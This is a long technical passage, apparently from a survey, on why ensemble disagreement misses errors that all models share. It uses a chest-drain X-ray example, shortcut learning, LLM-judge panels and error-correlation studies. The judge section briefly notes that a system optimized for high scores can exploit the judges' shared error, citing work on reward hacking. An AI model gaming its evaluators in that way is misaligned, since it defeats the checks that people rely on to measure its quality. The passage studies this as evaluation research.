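Checking every question by hand is slow, but models' answers can help find suspect ones. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), the paper behind the Stanford post, describes a method that flags questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers for experts to review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. Removing suspect questions does not always eliminate shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible errors in the answer key, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

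### Noise in the reference

Open-ended work such as essays often has no answer key, so researchers use language models as judges. They estimate each judge's error by subtracting a stronger judge's score from its own. Afrin and Shihab (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026) show that noise in the stronger judge's scores adds a false common error to these estimates.

Let judge i's score be the true quality q plus an error e_i, and let the reference be q + η, where η is the reference's own error. Subtracting the reference from the score leaves e_i − η, so the same η enters every judge's apparent error. If η is independent of the judges' errors and has variance τ², then for any two judges

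Cov(e_i − η, e_j − η) = Cov(e_i, e_j) + τ²

If the judges' errors are independent and the reference is as noisy as each judge, the apparent error correlation is 0.5, and nine judges seem equivalent to only 1.8 independent judges. Disagreement among the judges does not reveal this distortion, because the reference's error, η, cancels when one judge's apparent error is subtracted from another's.

Two references with independent errors η₁ and η₂ solve the problem. Measure one judge's error against the first reference and the other judge's against the second:

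Cov(e_i − η₁, e_j − η₂) = Cov(e_i, e_j)

The noise drops out because η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the method recovered the true value almost exactly at every noise level. They did not validate it on real judges, and suitable references may be hard to find. Two reference models from different families ranked answers to maths problems somewhat similarly (rank correlation 0.42), but tended to rank answers to open-ended prompts in opposite orders (−0.21). Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the references work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

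References that share the judges' errors cause the opposite problem, by hiding common error. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, models this by assuming that the two references contain fractions λ₁ and λ₂ of the judges' common error. The two-reference method then detects only (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) of that error's variance. If each reference contains half of the common error, the method detects a quarter of the variance. If either reference contains all of the common error, the method detects none.

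Sunkavalli proposes estimating these fractions from at least two judges and two references, assuming that a single common factor explains the judges' shared errors. Both real panels tested, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, failed the preliminary check of that assumption.

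## Why disagreement cannot reveal an error that every model makes

The measures of shared error described so far all need an answer key or some other reference. A hospital has no such reference for a new patient, so a disagreement alarm works from the models' answers alone. For this reason, it cannot find an error that every model makes:

1. The alarm flags an input only if at least two models give different answers.
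2. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models differ only if one is right and the other is wrong.
3. If a share θ(x) of all possible training runs get input x wrong, two independent runs differ on x with probability θ(1−θ) + (1−θ)θ, or 2θ(1−θ).
4. If every run gets x wrong, θ(x) is 1 and this probability is zero. Retraining with new seeds will never produce a model that disagrees.

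The rest of the argument follows from the first two premises by arithmetic, so the open question is how often inputs with θ near 1 occur in practice. When there are more than two possible answers, the argument covers only the inputs on which every run gives the same wrong answer.

The probability that two runs disagree, 2θ(1−θ), is largest at θ = 0.5, where they disagree half the time. It is symmetric around that value, so two runs disagree 9.5% of the time whether θ is 0.05 or 0.95. An input that nearly every run gets right therefore produces as much disagreement as one that nearly every run gets wrong.

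### Twenty patients the alarm never flags

Suppose 100 patients come to the emergency department. Twenty have an untreated collapsed lung, which every training run misses (θ = 1). On each of the other 80, each run errs independently with probability 0.05. The average error rate is (20 × 1 + 80 × 0.05)/100, or 24%. Two runs disagree on 80 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 7.6 patients on average, none of whom are among the 20. One run makes 24 errors on average, and comparing it with a second run exposes only 3.8 of them.

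With ten runs, the alarm flags about 32 patients. All of them are still among the 80, and the models' majority vote is already correct for nearly every one.

More runs help if θ is below 1, because the chance that K independent runs are all wrong on an input is θ^K. This chance falls quickly as K grows if θ is moderate, but very slowly if θ is near 1.

| Failure share θ | Two runs disagree | All of ten runs wrong | Runs needed for a 95% chance that at least one is right |
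|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 35% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 90% | 299 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

Training 299 models is expensive, and it would also produce many false alarms. By symmetry, the same alarm would flag 95% of the inputs that only one run in a hundred gets wrong, so a person would have to check many patients whom almost every model had classified correctly.

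### Shared rules, split rules and noise

Runs can disagree because they have learned different rules, or for reasons unrelated to the rules. We can compare three possibilities for 100 patients with untreated collapsed lungs: every run learns the drain rule, half the runs learn the drain rule and half learn the lung rule, or each run independently has an even chance of getting each patient right.

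| | All runs learn the drain rule | Half learn each rule | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ for each patient | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average disagreement between two runs | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Errors made by one run | 100 | 0 or 100 | Usually 40 to 60 |
| Errors missed by a two-model alarm | 100 | 100 with probability 25%, otherwise none | About 25 |

The last two columns have the same average disagreement but different risks. If the runs split between rules, one pair in four misses the whole group, and the other pairs miss nobody. If the errors are random, every pair misses about a quarter of the patients.

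McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found examples that resemble all three. They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They repeated the training 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. On 9,815 test examples like those in training, all 100 runs were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526. Each run was about 84% accurate, so those 526 made up roughly a third of a typical run's errors. Some had doubtful labels. Others were pairs of sentences that used nearly the same words with different meanings, which suggests that the runs shared a rule of accepting a conclusion if its words overlap with the original sentence. The runs split evenly on eight examples, which McCoy and colleagues think probably lay close to a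 boundary that most runs placed similarly.

The runs differed much more on sentences built to break the word-overlap rule. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. The best and worst runs would disagree on about two thirds of the swaps, while two runs near 0% would hardly ever disagree.

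With labelled data, an engineer can tell whether runs disagree because they learned different rules or because they make random errors. If errors are random, knowing that a run got one input right doesn't help predict whether it gets another right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested this by training a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Of these runs, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%.

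For n test inputs with independent errors, the variance of the error rate across runs should be

(1/n²) × Σ θ(x_i)(1 − θ(x_i))

This formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points for Jordan's classifiers, and the measured value was 0.149. A much larger value would mean that some runs are better than others across many inputs, as happens when they learn different rules. For the last two columns of the table above, the formula gives a standard deviation of 5 errors per run, but the true value is 50 if the runs split between rules.

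Differences of this kind grow when the test data change. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and used the excess variance to estimate how much their true accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Jordan does not know why accuracy varied more on sketches, though it would if different runs had learned different rules. The method cannot detect a rule that every run shares, because θ(1 − θ) is then zero and so is the measured variance.

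### Numerical scores

Language models used as judges give numerical scores, which rarely match exactly. Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement between such judges still reflects only part of their error. Suppose J judges score the same response, and judge j's score is

r_j = q + c + u_j

Here q is the response's true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and u_j is judge j's own error. The errors are independent of each other and average zero. Afrin and Shihab define disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. Subtracting the mean removes both q and c, so

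expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Averaging the scores reduces the judges' own errors but leaves the shared one in place:

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Suppose a panel of four judges has no shared error and Var(u) = 4. Its expected disagreement is 3, and the variance of its average error is 1. A second panel, also of four judges, has shared errors with Var(c) = 4, and Var(u) = 0.4. Its expected disagreement is only 0.3, but the variance of its average error is 4.1, so an engineer who preferred the panel with less disagreement would choose the worse one.

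The same result can be shown geometrically, without relying on this particular model. The judges' errors on a response form a vector of J numbers, which is the sum of two perpendicular vectors. One repeats the average error J times, and the other contains each judge's deviation from that average. Once differences in the judges' general strictness are removed, disagreement measures only the deviations. The average error is called the common-mode error, and a system optimized for high scores can exploit it.

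A cleverer statistic would not solve the problem. Choose any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero. Add h to the true quality of each response and subtract it from every judge's error. Each score is then

(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j

where e_j is judge j's total error. The scores are unchanged, and so is anything calculated from them, including disagreement.

For example, suppose every judge gives essay A 8 points and essay B 6. The judges may be right, or A may deserve 6 and B 8, with every judge biased toward A's confident style. In the second case h is −2 for A and +2 for B, but the scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the judges' scores cannot identify common-mode error without an outside reference or further assumptions. Assuming that the judges' errors are independent would rule out a shared bias, but that assumption is the one in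 doubt.

In research on uncertainty estimates, *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) divides a model's expected error into noise in the data, variance and bias. Variance is how much retrained models differ from their average, and bias is how far that average is from the truth. Disagreement among an ensemble's members estimates some of the variance but none of the bias. *DEUP* (2021) makes the same point about ensembles whose members all fail in the same way. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that randomness in training appears to cause more of the variance than the choice of training data does. Training models that differ only in their random seed may therefore capture most of the variance, but it still doesn't measure the bias.

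More data of the same kind may not remove bias. In an example from *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), an ensemble with a large training set became highly confident in a wrong solution because none of its members could represent the correct one.

### When disagreement matches the error rate

On familiar data, disagreement can be a good estimate of error. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained 100 image classifiers on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with different initial weights. The classifiers were wrong on 33.7% of test images on average, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7%. A pair's disagreement could have ranged from zero, if both made identical errors, to about 67%, if they never failed on the same image.

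This seems to contradict the argument that disagreement misses shared errors. For yes-or-no questions, however, the two rates are equal only under a specific condition:

E[2θ(1 − θ)] = E[θ]

2E[θ] − 2E[θ²] = E[θ]

E[θ²] = E[θ]/2

E[θ²] is the rate at which two runs are both wrong. The condition therefore means that when one run is wrong, another is also wrong exactly half the time. Among the 100 emergency patients, a single run is wrong on 24% and two runs are both wrong on 20.2%, so a second run shares 84% of the first run's errors. The two runs disagree on 7.6% of patients, which is about a third of the error rate.

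Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate equals the error rate if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that when a share q of the runs give a particular answer, that answer is right for a share q of such inputs. Take the patients for whom a share q of runs answer "collapsed". Two runs disagree on them with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that a share q of these patients have a collapsed lung, and a share 1 − q of the runs miss it. The other 1 − q are healthy, and a share q of the runs get them wrong. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).

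A shared wrong rule breaks calibration in cases where all the runs agree. When no run answers "collapsed", q is zero, so if the ensemble were calibrated, no patient in this group would have a collapsed lung. But the group includes all the hospital's patients with untreated collapsed lungs.

Even when the disagreement rate equals the error rate, the runs may not disagree about the inputs they get wrong. Suppose θ, the share of runs that get a patient wrong, is 1 for 10% of patients, 0.25 for 80% and zero for the rest. The average error rate and the average rate at which two runs disagree are then both 30%, but two runs never disagree about the 10% of patients that every run gets wrong.

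Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, which an engineer could use to measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, called the approach circular for this reason, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. Kirsch and Gal also tested an ensemble of 25 networks and found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and worse still when some of the test images came from a different source.

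The disagreement rate can differ from the error rate on familiar data too. In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024) sorted CIFAR-10 images into five groups by how blue they were, and trained and tested models within each group. In one group, the models were wrong on 41% of images but disagreed on only 31%. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, each run was wrong on about 16% of the familiar examples, while two runs disagreed on only 6.9%.

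### Conflicting shortcuts

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann argue in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) that learning a spurious feature can make models disagree more. Only one mapping from inputs to labels is correct, so when models conflict, at least one must be relying on misleading patterns.

They tested this by sorting handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9). In some training sets, they coloured images according to class. They showed ensembles of three networks uncoloured images of the digit 0, which none had seen in training. When 95% or 100% of the training images were coloured, the networks gave confident but conflicting answers for most zeros. When no training images were coloured, the networks' confidence and disagreement varied widely from image to image.

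The result depends on the test images having none of the three colours and belonging to none of the three classes. Neither the colour rule nor the digit rule determines an answer for an uncoloured zero, so networks that have learned the same colour rule can differ arbitrarily on it. But if the image were a 7 in the colour of the first class, the colour rule would give a definite wrong answer, and all three networks would share it.

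The untreated patient is like the coloured 7 because the absence of a drain gives the models a clear answer. In the training data, patients without a drain were always healthy. Disagreement is likely to reveal a spurious feature if the learned rule gives no clear answer on the new input, or if different runs have learned different spurious features. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that models may all adopt the same shortcut and therefore not disagree. In one of their tests, where the cue was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the networks began to agree again as training continued.

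### Whether low confidence can help

Models that agree on a wrong answer may still report high uncertainty about it. This is most likely if the training data contradict their shared rule. In an artificial example, Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble to fit a curve that was hard to learn in one region, although the data there had almost no noise. The networks all missed the curve in similar ways, so their disagreement was low. But each network also estimated how noisy the data were, and this estimate was high in that region because it included the network's error in fitting the curve. An alarm based on the estimate would have flagged the region.

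For the hospital, the benefit depends on how many training patients are exceptions to the drain rule. Suppose half the patients are sick, and the drain predicts the label correctly for 75% of both the sick and the healthy. A calibrated model that looked only at the drain would give patients with a drain a 75% probability of collapse and patients without one 25%. It would be equally uncertain about every patient, so a confidence threshold would flag either all of them or none. The hospital's actual training data contain no exceptions, so its models don't show even this general uncertainty.

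Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested what happens when a model withholds its least confident answers. They used five datasets with known spurious features and tracked accuracy both overall and on the group that each model handled worst. Withholding answers improved overall accuracy on all five datasets. But on photographs of celebrities, where the model had to identify hair colour and the spurious feature was gender, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model withheld more answers, since the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was confident.

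One of the datasets closely resembles the hospital example. The models looked for fluid around the lung on chest X-rays, and the spurious feature was a support device such as a chest tube. Withholding answers sometimes raised and sometimes lowered accuracy on the worst group. The clearest improvement came on a sentence task like McCoy and colleagues', where withholding half the answers raised accuracy on the worst group from 65% to 75%. But accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups widened.

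Language models can also repeat an error with confidence. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied four open models from 2024. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and 15 randomly sampled ones. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each detection method distinguished errors from correct answers.

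| Method | Errors that varied between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between sampled answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer was true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Variation between answers was useless for detecting self-consistent errors, as expected, and the model's own probabilities were only slightly better. Asking the model to check its answer worked best of the three, but the results were uneven. These results come from repeated samples of one model, so they do not show what separate training runs would produce. A different model often avoided the same mistake. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model had made self-consistent errors.

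## Why separate training runs adopt the same wrong rule

A disagreement alarm misses an error when the failure share θ(x) is close to 1, so the alarm's usefulness depends on how often separate training runs learn the same wrong rule. They do so partly because the training method tends to settle on the simplest or most conspicuous feature, and partly because of the material they learn from, including their labels and any earlier model they start from. Changing the random seed changes neither the method nor the material.

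### Simplicity

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, works by reducing the loss, a number measuring how badly a network's answers fit the labels. For a yes-or-no question, let m be the margin, which is how strongly the network's score favours the correct answer (negative if it favours the wrong one). The usual loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the example's pull on the weights is proportional to

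1 / (1 + e^m)

For the hospital's classifier, training goes roughly as follows:

1. At the start, m is near zero for every X-ray, and each exerts a pull of 0.5.
2. Small changes to the weights are enough to detect the drain, which looks similar in every image. Detecting the edge of a collapsed lung takes several layers working together, so equally small changes achieve little.
3. The drain's influence on the score therefore grows first. Since the drain fits every label, m rises on every X-ray.
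4. At m = 5, each X-ray's pull is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker than at the start. Only this weak pull is left to teach the network about the edge of the lung.
5. Training ends with the loss near zero and the lung rule barely developed.

Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated an extreme form of it on artificial data. In one dataset, each example consisted of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. One number separated the two classes with a single cut, while each of the other 49 needed several.

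After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some features among the test examples to see which ones the networks used. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, but shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect. This held for three kinds of network and in a further test with 249 complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the training data, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

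They found the same with images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks all relied on the digit alone, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. If the task were to recognise vehicles, θ would be close to 1 for any image of a 0 above a truck. On the artificial data, even ensembles of independently trained models ignored every complex feature.

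Training data can push a network to learn a better rule if they include exceptions to the simple one. An exception has a negative margin under the simple rule, so it keeps producing large gradients. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) tested this with artificial features and an unlimited supply of new examples. The networks eventually learned the intended rule perfectly, even when the spurious feature agreed with it 99% of the time. Learning took longer when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label, and the networks retained that feature even after learning the intended rule.

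When data is limited, a network can rely on a simple, imperfect rule and memorise the exceptions instead of learning a more accurate rule. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the simple feature could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature. They reached 98% to almost 100% accuracy on the training data but only about 95% on new data, which suggests that they had memorised the exceptions.

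### Availability

When several features fit the labels equally well, separate training runs still tend to learn to use the same one. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on drawings in which colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on drawings that combined these cues in new ways, so that each answer showed which cue the network had used. Three architectures, each trained from ten random starting points, all relied mainly on colour. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied mainly on size instead.

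Scimeca and colleagues explain this order by how complex a network each cue requires. The smallest network that could learn the labels from colour had about 1,200 adjustable weights, compared with 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. They argue that far more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. They tested this by starting training at increasing distances from a solution based on shape. The further away they started, the more the trained networks relied on colour. The pattern was weaker on photographs of faces, where the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated.

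A network can also favour a conspicuous feature over a better predictor. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They trained an image network on pictures of a circle and a square. Both shapes' colours indicated the label, and the square's colour was right 90% of the time. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied on the circle's colour more than an optimal classifier would, even if that colour was the less reliable guide.

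Their theory, which uses several approximations, gives a formula for how very wide two-layer networks trade off a feature's availability against how well it predicts the class. Let a be the feature's availability and μ be a measure of how far apart its average values are for the two classes. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28. A feature four times as available can match it with a μ of only 0.32, which corresponds to being right about 63% of the time. The theory predicts no bias toward more available features in purely linear networks.

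Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect in bird photographs like those Lee and colleagues used. Networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and classified birds against mismatched backgrounds more accurately when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed the background's colour. Availability and predictivity may be hard to separate in practice, because *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a spurious feature's measured availability rises with its correlation to the label.

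### A common order of learning

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks also learn individual examples in much the same order. They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, an image network, on ImageNet from different random starting points. At each stage of training, they recorded the share of copies that classified each image correctly. Within a few passes through the data, nearly all the copies were right on some images and nearly all were wrong on others. As training continued, images moved from the second group to the first. If the copies had learned independently, the shares for most images would have been close to the average accuracy.

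To compare learning order across architectures, the researchers scored each image by how early in training the networks got it right. The correlation between scores was 0.99 for two groups of ResNet-50 copies and 0.87 for ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much weaker network. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. So when the two architectures had equal accuracy, they made mostly the same errors.

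Hacohen and colleagues split a set of training images at random and trained a separate group of networks on each part, but all the groups learned the test images in almost the same order. So a hospital that trained each of its ten models on a different random sample of the same X-rays would probably gain little diversity.

Networks can learn a spurious feature very early in this process. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, studied the chest-drain case using prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. The average depth was about 53 layers when every patient with a collapsed lung in the dataset had a drain, and 75 when none did. When they trained a network on the original X-ray collection, some images already had a low prediction depth after one pass through the data. Heat maps showed that the early layers were responding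 to drains and other irrelevant marks.

### Shared data, labels and pretrained models

Models can also share a wrong rule because their training data has the same flaw. Murali and colleagues give an example from COVID-19 detection, in which the X-rays of infected patients came from one public collection and those of uninfected patients from another. Their network relied on areas outside the lungs, probably because the two collections differed in ways unrelated to the disease. Any team that combines these collections in the same way introduces the same spurious feature, whatever network it trains. Language models face a similar risk when their developers use overlapping text from the web. If a false claim appears much more often than its correction in that text, all the models are likely to learn it.

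Label errors have the same effect if they follow a pattern. Suppose the hospital takes its labels from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and the program always misses small collapses. Every run then learns to call small collapses healthy. Random label errors are less likely to produce a shared rule. When Hacohen and colleagues gave photographs of small mammals random labels, 100 networks memorised the labels, but not in a shared order.

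Starting from the same pretrained model is another source of shared errors. Developers often take a network already trained on a large general dataset and train it further on their own task. Features that pretraining made easy to extract are easy to extract for every model built on that network. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so their random seeds affected only the later training. Hermann and colleagues found that image networks pretrained on ImageNet also relied too much on backgrounds.

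Training on another model's outputs can be worse. Suppose one of the hospital's drain classifiers labels a new set of X-rays that includes untreated patients, and the hospital trains ten more models on those labels. The original labels fitted both the lung rule and the drain rule, but the new labels mark untreated patients as healthy. The lung rule no longer fits the training data, so even a learning method that would have favoured it is now more likely to learn the drain rule.

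### Do capable models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that capable models are becoming more alike internally, even when their architectures, data and training objectives differ. They compared models' representations, the lists of numbers into which networks convert their inputs. For each input, they found which other inputs each model represented most similarly, then measured how much two models' sets overlapped. Among 78 image models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another. In a comparison using pictures and their captions, language models that predicted text better were also more similar to image models.

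"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better able to find the best representation, and larger models may have a stronger bias toward simple solutions. The paper proposes that models are converging on an accurate statistical model of the world, which should reduce false statements. But it also predicts that the biases of larger models will "more accurately reflect the data's biases", which would not help if the data are misleading.

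The similarity between language and image models was also modest. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, though chance would give only about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong alignment.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) questioned how much of the convergence is real. It showed that some measures give wider networks higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. Reporting only the best match among all pairs of layers also raises the scores of deeper networks. The paper corrected for both effects by randomly re-pairing the pictures and captions and counting only similarity above the resulting level.

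The correction reduced the correlation between language ability and linear CKA, a measure that compares the overall structure of two representations, from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, but not on the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that correcting for the choice of the best-matching layers can itself remove the trend in overall structure, so broader convergence remains possible.

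Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more alike before training (a CKA score of 0.864) than after it (0.612). It attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared training data statistics, and finds that models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but argues that the test inputs also affect how similar two models appear. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that apparent alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared reality.

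Similar representations make a shared wrong rule more plausible, but they don't prove that the models share one. Two models could agree on which X-rays are similar because both group them by disease, or because both group them by whether a chest drain is visible. Models with similar representations can also use them differently, since a network can encode a feature without relying on it much.

### Changing only the method or only the data

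To test whether the learning method or the data leads neural networks to learn examples in the same order, Hacohen and colleagues changed each in turn and kept the other fixed. They first kept a standard image dataset and replaced the networks with AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers. AdaBoost's learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order, so the images alone did not determine the order. They then kept the networks and replaced the images with artificial striped patterns, and the common order largely disappeared. The shared order on ordinary photographs therefore depends on both the method and the data.

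The same comparison helps in choosing a remedy for a shared wrong rule.

| Cause of the shared rule | Change only the learning method | Change only the data |
|---|---|---|
| The spurious feature is easier to learn | May help | Helps if enough new examples break the pattern |
| The labels contain systematic errors | Unlikely to help | Helps if the new labels are correct |
| The labels come from a model with the wrong rule | Unlikely to help | Helps if the new labels come from a better source |
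| All the models start from the same pretrained model | Helps if the new models don't start from it | May help |

Changing the architecture helps only if it changes which feature is easier to learn. Murali and colleagues illustrate this with networks that must sort images of digits into odd and even. In the training images, a white patch is in one bottom corner for even digits and in the other for odd digits. An ordinary network can learn to use the patch's position, but a network that processes pieces of the image without regard to their position has to use the digit.

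### When training runs split

If two features are about equally easy to learn, small random differences can decide which one a run uses. In a simplified model, each feature's influence on the answer grows exponentially until one reaches a strength of 1, when the loss becomes too small for the other to catch up. If both grow at the same rate, the run uses whichever feature starts stronger, and about half the runs learn each rule.

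Now suppose the spurious feature grows twice as fast and starts at 0.01. By the time it has grown a hundredfold and reached 1, the intended feature has grown only tenfold. To reach 1 first, the intended feature would have to start above 0.1, ten times the spurious feature's starting strength. If random initial weights rarely produce such a large difference, nearly all runs learn the spurious feature.

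Murali and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They made images with a spurious feature in the top half and the intended feature in the bottom half. Each feature predicted the label perfectly. After training, they blanked out the top half and measured accuracy, where chance was 50%. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over four runs, with each feature's average prediction depth in brackets.

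| Spurious feature | Intended feature | Accuracy without the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of vehicles (6.8) | Pictures of clothing (3.9) | 99.0% ± 0.3 |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Pictures of clothing (3.9) | 50.8% ± 3.0 |
| Photographs of vehicles (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% ± 1.1 |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% ± 2.6 |
| Photographs of vehicles (6.8) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 99.5% ± 0.7 |
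| Japanese characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 68.8% ± 20.0 |

The networks ignored the spurious feature when it was harder than the intended one and relied on it in every run when it was clearly easier. In the last row, where the two features were closest in difficulty, the results varied far more, which could mean that different runs learned different rules. Four runs are too few to be sure, and some networks may have used both features.

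If each run in the last row had relied entirely on one feature, a mean accuracy of 68.8% would imply that about 62% of runs used the spurious one. Ten runs would then all use it only about 1% of the time, so checking for disagreement between runs would usually work. The chest X-ray runs don't seem to vary in this way. Prediction depth was much lower for patients with drains than for those without, and Kina and Petersen's ten runs all did about equally badly on the patients who didn't fit the pattern.

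## Error correlation across random seeds, architectures, objectives and datasets

If retraining a model with a new random seed mostly reproduces its errors, an engineer can instead change the architecture, the data or the objective (the quantity that training optimizes). Researchers, mostly studying image classifiers, have measured how much each change makes models' errors differ.

### Image networks fail alike, but not like people

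Early comparisons found that different models tended to make errors on the same images. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers of many designs (2,145 pairs). On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That corresponds to an error consistency of about 0.6.

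*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that the more accurate of two image classifiers rarely misclassified an image that the weaker one got right. Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one would therefore reveal few of the stronger model's errors.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen ImageNet networks with people, using line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. On all three, the networks' errors overlapped with each other more than people's errors did. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed pictures, so on those a person would have been a far more independent check on a network than a second network was. Even CORnet-S, designed to resemble the primate visual system, made errors like those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

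### Changing the ingredients of training

All sixteen of those networks learned from the same ImageNet labels, so their similarity might have come from how people trained networks at the time. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, tested this with 82 models. They compared a standard ResNet-50, which classifies 76.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, with models that differed from it in seed, hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate), architecture, objective or dataset.

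For each pair of models, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured error inconsistency, the share of images that exactly one of the two gets right. Unequal accuracy alone can make this large. A perfect model would differ from the ResNet-50 on 23.5% of images, which are all the images the ResNet-50 gets wrong. An average of two models can also score well just because one of them is better. The researchers therefore restricted their main comparison to models with accuracies between 74% and 78%.

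Error inconsistency also gives the share of images that both models miss. Adding the two error rates counts each joint error twice and every other error once, so

share both get wrong = (p₁ + p₂ − error inconsistency) / 2

The table applies this to six of their pairs. The last column is the accuracy when the two models' outputs are averaged.

| Second model | Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Exactly one right | Error correlation ρ | ResNet-50 errors it repeats | Accuracy of the average |
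|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Seed | 8.5% | 0.76 | 83% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4% | 0.68 | 75% | 78.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 14.7% | 0.60 | 73% | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 12.8% | 0.65 | 75% | 78.4% |
| CLIP-S | Objective and dataset | 16.9% | 0.54 | 66% | 80.4% |
| ALIGN | Objective and dataset | 23.0% | 0.37 | 53% | 83.4% |

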